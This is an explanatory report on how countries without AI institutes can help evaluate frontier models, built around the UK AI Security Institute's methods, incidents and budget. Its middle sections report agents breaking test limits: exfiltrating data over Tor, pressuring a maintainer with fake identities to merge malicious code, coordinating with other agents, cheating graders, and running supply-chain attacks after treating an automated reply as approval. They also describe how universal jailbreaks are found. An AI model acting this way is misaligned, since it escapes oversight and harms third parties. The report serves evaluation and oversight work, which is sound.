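# How countries without a national AI safety institute can contribute to frontier-model evaluation, and what the UK AI Security Institute shows

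## What national AI institutes do and which countries have one

A national AI institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Some have "safety" in their name, while others have "security" or "standards". The first appeared in 2023. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, identifies three functions: evaluating models, improving the science of evaluation, and sharing information among governments, companies and universities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the oldest and best-funded. Most countries have no such institute, although the same models reach their citizens. Their governments have to work out whether they can contribute to the testing or must rely on other people's results.

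### What the institutes test

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as newer ones overtake it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is an example from late 2026. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that AISI was testing it in October.

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology. The AI Security Institute ran one on the hacking skills of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Both models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test them. Kore and Dhawan list several methods that evaluators use. Some tests are automated, some measure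 how much further a person gets with the model's help than without it, and some have the model carry out a task as an agent with some autonomy.

*Safeguard testing* checks whether a model's protections against misuse hold. A tester might start with a request the model refuses, such as help growing a dangerous pathogen, then reword it, split it into harmless-looking pieces or present it as fiction until the model answers or the tester has nothing left to try. The two kinds of test measure different things, since a model can be capable of something dangerous and still reliably refuse to help with it.

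*Pre-release access* is permission to test a model before the public can use it. AISI's American counterpart has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix faults or withhold the model, which is especially important if it plans to publish the model's weights, because it cannot recall them afterward.

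However much it tests a system, AISI does not certify it or declare it "safe". Kore and Dhawan cite two good reasons for this from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Developers can train a model on the test questions, which inflates its score or makes its behaviour look better than it is. A small change to a product can also alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a buyer may learn little about one version from the test results of the previous one. A country that relies on someone else's test is therefore relying on a dated measurement of one version.

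### How the British institute began and what it may do

AISI grew out of a taskforce the British government set up in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise to let the government test their models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month.

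In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He called the change "the logical next step" and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse. Its remit excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kore and Dhawan consider this a fundamental pivot and connect it with a hardening US position. At a summit in Paris that month, the US vice president, JD Vance, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Kore and Dhawan also feared that the new remit left no room for long-term dangers.

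The first half of that reading seems overstated, and the second is out of date. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, written by the Centre for Future Generations in about September 2024, already listed chemical and biological risks, cybercrime and the loss of human control over AI among the institute's concerns. The renaming therefore did more to remove subjects than to add them. The institute also still works on long-term risks, and wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about them on 29 November 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reported the letter's main judgment, which the institute called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The institute did drop bias as a subject, though, so a government that wants to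 know how a model treats its own minorities should not expect AISI to find out.

The institute also changed departments in July 2026. It had belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but on 22 July the government announced that it would divide that department's functions among others. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) put AISI in the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government that supports the prime minister. AISI's website still describes it as a directorate of the old department. The move puts the institute nearer to the people who set policy. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute's former chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is now its vice-chair and also security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the new unit that drives AI strategy from the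 prime minister's office.

AISI can do research, test models and their built-in safeguards, and advise ministers. It also has a growing role in writing technical standards, which Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in an October 2026 speech. It cannot license a model, fine a developer or ban a release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI also has no legal power to compel companies to share their models, so it depends on their goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", but AISI still needs companies' consent.

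### Who has an institute

Lists of national AI institutes disagree, partly because they count different things. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that "10 other countries" have set up bodies like AISI, and they link the figure to the British government's announcement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Governments formed this group in Seoul in May 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Centre for Future Generations lists ten parties to the Seoul agreement besides the United Kingdom. One was the European Union, and five (Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea) had not yet announced much detail about their plans. Ten is therefore almost certainly the number of signatories besides the United Kingdom, and some of them had no laboratory.

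The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, houses the American body, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its latest name. The new wording follows an order President Trump signed in late September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* noted that for now both terms cover the same technologies. CAISI remains the handier abbreviation and appears on the centre's model assessments up to the summer of 2026.

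| Country or bloc | Body and parent | Main work, or state of plans | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working institutes** | | | |
| United Kingdom | AISI, Cabinet Office | Tests before and after release, research, advice | Cabinet Office, July 2026 |
| United States | CAISI (now CAISSI), NIST | Voluntary agreements with developers, national-security evaluations | NIST, late 2026 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, Information-technology Promotion Agency | Design of evaluations, research into standards | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
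| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Info-communications Media Development Authority | Testing, safe model design, checks on AI-made content | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
| France | AI Evaluation Center, run by a computer science institute and a metrology laboratory | New evaluations, recurring evaluation campaigns | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
| European Union | AI Office, European Commission | Enforcement of the EU's AI Act, evaluation of general-purpose models | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
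| **Announced or planned at the date shown** | | | |
| Canada | AI safety institute | Money in the 2024 federal budget; still "emerging" in 2025 | Kore and Dhawan, 2025 |
| Germany, India, Israel | No settled body | Part of a "second wave" of institutes | Kore and Dhawan, 2025 |
| Brazil | Institute for environmental uses of AI | Announced in Paris, February 2025 | Kore and Dhawan, 2025 |
| Australia, Italy, South Korea | No settled body | Joined the Seoul agreement, little detail on plans | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
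| **No institute** | | | |
| Kenya | None named | Takes part in the Network | Kore and Dhawan, 2025 |
| Most other countries | None | None | |

Only the British and American rows are based on official statements from 2026. The others are based on surveys from 2024 and 2025, and since then planned institutes may have opened and working ones may have changed their names. The middle group in particular therefore shows each country's status at the date given. Much of the confusion over Germany, Brazil and Israel arises because they appear on lists that include announced institutes but may not appear on lists limited to working laboratories. It is also unclear whether Brazil's institute would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, since it is planned for environmental applications. The table leaves out China because it did not join the Seoul agreement and because whether any Chinese body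 belongs in the first group depends on the definition.

### Why having an institute is a matter of degree

Even the top group includes different kinds of organisations. The European Union takes part in the Network through an office that enforces a law, and Singapore through a university-based research centre that dates from 2022, before people spoke of AI safety institutes. Kore and Dhawan also have a category for members that have no dedicated institute and must be represented by a ministry.

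The Centre for Future Generations argues that the EU's AI Office is not an AI safety institute. The European Commission designed it around the AI Act and added an institute's duties when the Network was formed. More than a hundred days after its launch, the office had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist. By its 81st day, AISI had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers. This is fair evidence of how quickly the two bodies started up in 2023 and 2024, but not of how well either tests models in 2026. The AI Office also has an advantage over AISI because it can enforce rules on developers, while AISI can only make requests. Singapore's experience suggests that an institute need not start from scratch. Its centre grew out of existing work and had already tried to break the protections of a frontier model when most of its peers had little public work to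 show.

National institutes differ in purpose as much as in form. CAISI's annual budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but the difference in their mandates matters more to other countries. NIST charges CAISI with testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, much as AISI does, but also with assessing "adversary" systems, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and securing American dominance of international standards. A country that relies on CAISI's findings may get excellent measurements, but CAISI is not a neutral evaluator.

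It helps to ask whether each body in the table has its own staff run tests, whether developers show it unreleased models, and whether it can compel them to. AISI's staff run tests, and developers show it unreleased models (with an interruption in the autumn of 2026), but it cannot compel them to. A country with no institute will lack this access almost by default, but it may have a university or a company that runs tests, and a parliament that could pass a law requiring developers to give access.

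### Three meanings of "contribute"

A country can contribute to frontier-model evaluation by running tests, supplying something the tests need, or using and spreading the results. These contributions differ greatly in what they require.

Testing a model means giving it tasks and scoring its answers. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking permission. For example, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, and a university group elsewhere could have run its own tests on the same weights. Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's agreement. According to AISI's figures, a country that tests only open-weight models finds hacking skills that the leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. That is late for a warning, but still early enough to help people who defend systems such as hospital networks,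 because no company can switch off an open-weight model.

A supplier, by contrast, does not need access to the model. Testing requires expertise, computing power, money, software and good questions, and any of these can come from outside the body that does the testing. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, is free to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. Non-governmental organisations can also be suppliers. NIST records a joint research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation.

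Using and spreading results is the loosest of the three. A ministry that merely reads and files a British test report benefits without contributing. It contributes when it acts on the report, for instance by refusing to buy a model, warning the hospitals that run it, or telling the testers how it misbehaved in use. CAISI has a practical agreement of this kind with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI when federal agencies buy it. A country with no testers could write similar conditions into its own contracts and rely on tests done elsewhere, provided that it can get the results. One possible source is AISI, whose capabilities and expertise Burnham offered to other countries on 30 November 2026 in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, without naming the countries or the terms.

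## How the UK institute tests a frontier model

The testing expertise that Burnham offered to other countries is a series of jobs, some of which outsiders already do for AISI. AISI's staff choose a risk, build tasks to measure it, get the model from its developer, set it up to perform as well as possible, run it repeatedly, grade the runs, and then decide who can see the results. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network, illustrates these steps well because AISI has published results on it for several models.

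### Choosing a risk and building the tasks

An evaluation starts with a harm that the government wants early warning of, such as an AI system breaking into a company's network without human help. To choose which harms to test for, the testers need to know what real attackers do. AISI gets much of this knowledge from other parts of the British state. Its research agenda lists the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as partners. A country without an institute may well have a cyber agency that knows which of its hospitals and power companies run old, exposed systems. That agency could suggest risks to test even if it employed no AI researchers. AISI might not take up the suggestions, because it sets its programme partly by the British government's priorities.

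AISI next builds the tasks. For hacking, it began in 2023 with questions in a chat window and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to reach hidden data, the "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, while a real intruder has to chain together dozens of steps on many machines, so AISI turned to *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities.

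"The Last Ones" is a range with 32 steps, from a first look around a corporate network to full control of it. The intruder already has access to the network when the attack begins. The designers planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a chain. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

Outsiders can supply this part of the work. AISI credits SpecterOps, an American security company, with designing and building its ranges. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, with hosting, to governments and AI companies. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) is a free alternative with eight simulated company networks, totalling 156 machines, and 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Its developers have already tested six frontier systems on it. However, AI companies can train models on an open range, deliberately or by accident, and a high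 score may then reflect memory more than skill. A private range avoids this problem, but fewer people can check it for mistakes.

Testers also need to know how hard a task is for a person. AISI keeps a separate suite of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks to estimate how long a task models can complete. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it timed human experts on just over a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Security professionals in almost any country could help supply the missing timings. They would have to keep the tasks secret but would not need access to an unreleased model.

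### Getting the model and drawing out its ability

AISI has to get a closed model from its developer, and the version it receives often differs from the one the public gets later. For cyber tests, AISI can switch off the developer's *classifiers*, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so that a blocked request does not hide what the model can do. A university that pays for the public version tests the model and its filters together, so if the model fails a hacking task, the university may not be able to tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter stopped it. This problem mostly disappears with open-weight models, because anyone who runs one decides which outside filters to use.

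Results can also differ between versions of the same model. After its April test of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version. The earlier version had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also solved AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never solved it. Both versions had the same name, so a government that reads a result for "Mythos Preview" needs to know which one AISI tested.

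The next step is *elicitation*, which means giving the model the prompts, tools and computing it needs to show its full ability. On "The Last Ones", AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or piece of a word). Scores were still rising at that limit, so the published figures are probably too low. Good elicitation takes engineers who know how a model tends to fail and how to help it past the failure, but they need not work for an institute. In November 2024 AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations and for *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, and in July 2025 it published a protocol for elicitation experiments. A team elsewhere could develop a better scaffold on an open-weight model and share it, though the scaffold might need adjusting for a closed model the team has never used.

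### What ten runs can show

A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI repeats each test. Ten attempts are still very few. A 95% confidence interval shows how few, because it gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 3 successes in 10, the standard "exact" method finds a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U* such that

P(3 or more successes in 10, if the true rate is *L*) = 0.025

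P(3 or fewer successes in 10, if the true rate is *U*) = 0.025

The solutions are *L* = 0.067 and *U* = 0.652, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The table shows the same calculation for AISI's other published results, including those for Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI built later.

| Range | Model and date of publication | Completed runs that succeeded | 95% interval |
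|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
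| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 overlap heavily. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from a true rate of 60%. The completions on "The Last Ones" alone therefore cannot show that the newer version was better, although its success on the second range also suggests that it was. They also cannot show that GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview were equally good, even though their scores are identical.

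Ten runs are enough to show that a model can do something at all, which is often what a government most wants to know. No model had finished "The Last Ones" before Mythos Preview, and a single genuine completion would have proved that a model could. An attacker whose failures go unnoticed can also keep trying. Even at a true success rate of 7%, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

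AISI learns more from each run by counting the steps a model completes. The first Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps. The first Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", which is about attacking industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems.

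The main weakness of "The Last Ones" is that the range has no security staff defending the network and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. More runs would not have fixed this. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

AISI tried to fix this with Zero Energy, a range it spent five months building with SpecterOps. It added stronger security controls and did not plant a route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models then solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

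The success rates here are convincing, but there are doubts about the range itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from their starting machine, that AISI had turned off one of Windows' password protections, and that no security team was watching. Irregular, a private evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that in its own tests the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy was not fully hardened, as AISI's own caveats suggest. This is why a second evaluator with different tasks is useful, and it need not be a national institute.

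### Grading the runs

Software can grade a model's attempt at a cyber range by checking whether the model reached a given step or, in Zero Energy, whether it produced the correct hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password. But a model can get a correct answer by cheating, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to check the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, to see how it got its result. AISI has released two open-source tools that help with this, Inspect Scout and Transect.

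Transcript readers also catch the testers' own errors. Outside experts could do this work and might notice things the test's designers overlook. The NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's security design, for example, but did not catch the faulty router. Confidentiality limits who can read the transcripts, because a record of a successful attack is also a partial guide to carrying one out. AISI could share it with a foreign cyber agency or a vetted evaluator, but hardly with an open pool of volunteers. In biology and chemistry, where many answers are open-ended, grading may also require specialists who can judge whether a laboratory procedure would work.

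### The 122 runs of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI's transcripts contained evidence of a much more serious problem than cheating. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. Its staff isolated the agents from AISI's other systems but gave them live internet access to download tools. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour.

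AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models stayed within the limits in all 44 of their combined runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

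Most of the behaviour behind the 21% came from one agent's sustained activity, so the figure does not describe Mythos 5 in general. That agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts and files. The runs were therefore not independent, so the kind of interval calculated above for "The Last Ones" would not be valid here.

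AISI thinks the agents were simply trying to solve the task. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others an agent broke the limits even though it had everything it needed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised AISI's technical report, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI was not certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. On 23 October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 behaved this way.

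The delay in detection is worrying for a country that wants to run such tests itself. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July through general security monitoring not designed to watch the evaluation. Until then, protection came from strangers, such as the maintainer who turned down the code and a member of the public who opened a suspicious file in an isolated environment. A university or ministry can buy a range from a company, but whoever runs the agents has to contain them, watch them live and answer to the people they reach.

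AISI has since begun requiring staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Some of these measures were in place for Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran all of those evaluations with the internet off, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* adds that AISI separately monitored the models to keep them within the test's limits. AISI also said it intended to have METR, a non-profit evaluator, independently review the July incident.

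### Turning the incident into a test

AISI then checked whether other models would do the same thing. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the cyber classifiers off, but this time in a simulation with no connection to live systems. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. The testers then watched to see whether it would attack simulated targets outside its assignment with a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use.

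GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

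The 29.2% does not predict how often the model would do this in ordinary use, because AISI built the scenario around a known failure and removed the filters meant to prevent it. The comparison between models is more informative, since the older ones completed far fewer attacks in the same tests. Even that comparison has a weakness, which AISI calls *simulation awareness*. A model that spots signs of a simulation might attack more freely than it would in the real world because nothing is at stake, or more cautiously because it suspects someone is watching.

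AISI could judge this better if it knew how the developer had trained the model, but it has no power to demand that information and normally tests a finished model without it. A model might avoid an attack because it has learned a general rule or because its training included a scenario much like the test, and the two can look the same from outside. On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised its account of the model to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training. An outside tester has to take OpenAI's word for this. OpenAI also warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

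The Astra test also shows a use for information that governments without an institute may hold. AISI concluded that records of past incidents are valuable for assessing a model's behaviour. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. Australia now has its own institute, but the next government to suffer such an intrusion may not. That government's server logs could still help others build a realistic test. However, incident records only help testers look for failures that have already happened.

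### Testing the safeguards

The main public results of AISI's safeguard testing are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the results. AISI found a way past the protections of every system it tested, and the strength of those protections varied between companies. Its testers needed minutes to find a *universal jailbreak* (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next, which the department describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

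That is real progress, but from a low starting point. If the earlier model took ten minutes to jailbreak, forty times as long is still less than seven hours, or about one working day for a professional. The figure also depends on the tester's skill, since a less skilled tester would take longer and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems, so the hours of human effort in the December report may already overstate how well such protections hold.

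This work needs skilled attackers and, for closed models, a company that agrees to let them try. Private firms and some universities have such people. Safeguards in open-weight models are easier for outsiders to study. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models, whose developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data. The study found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if somebody trains the model further. A university with biologists and enough computing power could repeat it.

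### Who sees the results, and when

The institute reports its findings to developers first, because they can act on them before release. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a repost of OpenAI's account, describes how AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and involved roughly weekly meetings and special configurations of the models. Another government could not easily join meetings like these, because they deal with faults the company has not yet fixed.

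British ministers and security agencies also get some results before the public does. AISI briefs national security partners and runs exercises with them. It shared the Zero Energy findings with the prime minister before publishing them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The NCSC then used the findings to advise British organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to patch exposed systems within hours. Another country's cyber agency could issue the same advice on the day of publication without doing any testing.

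However, it would be acting later than the British. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and that OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. The results came out on 1 December, when the public had had the model for about two weeks. The gap was longer for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published its system card on 3 September, and AISI published its findings on the supply-chain attacks on 28 September. Trend estimates can take longer still. In February 2026 AISI calculated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but it kept this estimate internal until May.

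AISI may never publish some results. In 2026, up to 26 October, its list of posts included separate reports on the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, but none on a single named model's abilities in biology. In the *Trends Report*, AISI wrote about biology in general terms, saying that models now outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. It makes sense to be vague about which model would most help somebody make a weapon, but a health ministry that wants to know whether to worry about a particular model will therefore need a confidential channel to AISI.

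The public material also goes out of date quickly. The *Trends Report* put success on apprentice-level hacking tasks at about 50% in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023, and estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Within two months AISI had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and by May two models had exceeded the faster trend. The report, which came out seven months before the runs of July 2026, also found that none of the models it covered had shown spontaneous harmful behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

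### Whether companies change their models

The British government says that AISI's work makes models safer. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. When the report came out, Narayan said that the institute works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before models are widely used. Both claims come from the government, which sponsors the institute, and neither document's description of this work identifies a specific fault and how it was fixed.

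OpenAI's account from September 2025 is more specific, but its clearest example appears to come from CAISI, the US institute. CAISI reported weaknesses that could have let an attacker take remote control of a ChatGPT Agent session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that a government tester can get a product changed quickly, but only indirect evidence about AISI. Over the same period, AISI tested biological safeguards in repeated rounds. Its findings probably led to some changes, since repeated rounds make little sense unless the company changes something between them.

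The 40-fold rise in the time needed for a jailbreak is consistent with that reading but does not prove it. Companies also have their own testers and reasons to improve, and AISI has no comparison group of developers whose models it did not test.

It is harder to tell whether AISI's tests led to changes in the Astra models. Punto Informatico links OpenAI's decision to suspend the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra to the danger AISI had demonstrated in GPT-6 Astra, that existing protections might not be enough for later models. But OpenAI also runs its own alignment tests and could have based the decision on those. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested. That does not show that AISI prompted them, since AISI had deliberately tested without the public safeguards and finished only days before the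 release. AISI could provide much better evidence by publishing one complete case after the repair: the fault it reported, the date, what the company changed, and the result of AISI's retest.

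## What testing costs in money, staff and computing

AISI had a budget of £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and now employs more than 100 technical staff. A small country could hardly match this, and it would get less for each pound because a secure place to run dangerous tests costs much the same for seven people as for a hundred. Computing is a growing part of the cost, since AISI has found that tests with a small computing budget can make a model look far less capable than it is.

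### AISI's budget and staff

Published figures for AISI's funding run from £60 million to £360 million, mostly because they cover different periods. The official figures come from the research spending plans of AISI's former parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Those four years total £240 million, the figure Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported from the government's June 2025 settlement. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, refers to "the £240 million it got from the British government in 2025", which a reader could easily mistake for one year's funding.

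The plan is a 9% cut from 2026/27, before inflation. DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations" and warned that its figures were a guide and might not match what it eventually spent. Actual spending is harder to establish because DSIT's (2026) annual report for 2025/26 breaks down spending by main area, with no separate line for AISI.

The £360 million comes from a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. The article gives no period for the figure, but it is not an annual budget, and it matches none of DSIT's figures. The budget for 2025/26 and the plan for the following four years total £306 million, so the newspaper may have included some earlier spending or swapped two digits. Adding £120 million of new money to the £240 million would also give £360 million, but the government announced the new money five months after the article came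 out.

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the extra £120 million on 24 October, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the chancellor, John Healey, included it in the Budget. Neither article gives the period the money covers. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

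AISI has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report, roughly triple the number in May 2024, when it had just over 30 technical researchers. The whole institute must be larger, because AISI lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees", but it probably used the technical figure.

Salaries for technical staff account for surprisingly little of AISI's budget. AISI pays technical staff below senior leadership at most about £145,000 a year. If 100 people earned that, their pay would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the £66 million budget for 2025/26. The rest has to cover other teams, pensions and payroll taxes, contractors, computing, and research grants, for which AISI can raise more than £15 million. AISI also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, which it lists separately from its budget,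 so a government that matched the £66 million would still lack some of AISI's resources.

### What other governments spend

The table compares AISI with its American and Canadian counterparts, in their own currencies.

| Institute | Published sum | Period | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, United Kingdom | £66 million | Financial year 2025/26 | £66 million | DSIT |
| AISI, United Kingdom | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | DSIT |
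| AISI, United Kingdom | £120 million extra | Not stated | Unknown | The Straits Times |
| CAISI, United States | About US$10 million | 2026 | About US$10 million | The Indian Express |
| Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | C$10 million | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |

Three institutes are too few to show what a typical one costs, and the table omits those of Australia, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and France. The American figure is unofficial and comes from a newspaper, but it is consistent with the Associated Press's estimate that CAISI has about one-eighth of AISI's budget. AISI's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used.

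Canada's C$10 million a year pays for a different kind of institute from AISI. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a small office in the ministry handles policy and international work, while two existing bodies handle the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research distributes grants, including ten announced in June 2025, and the National Research Council runs 13 government-directed projects. Their subjects include evaluations of AI models, but also deepfake detection, safe robots and AI-generated material in the courts. Using existing bodies saved Canada the cost of building a laboratory, but its spending is not a good estimate of what a smaller AISI would cost.

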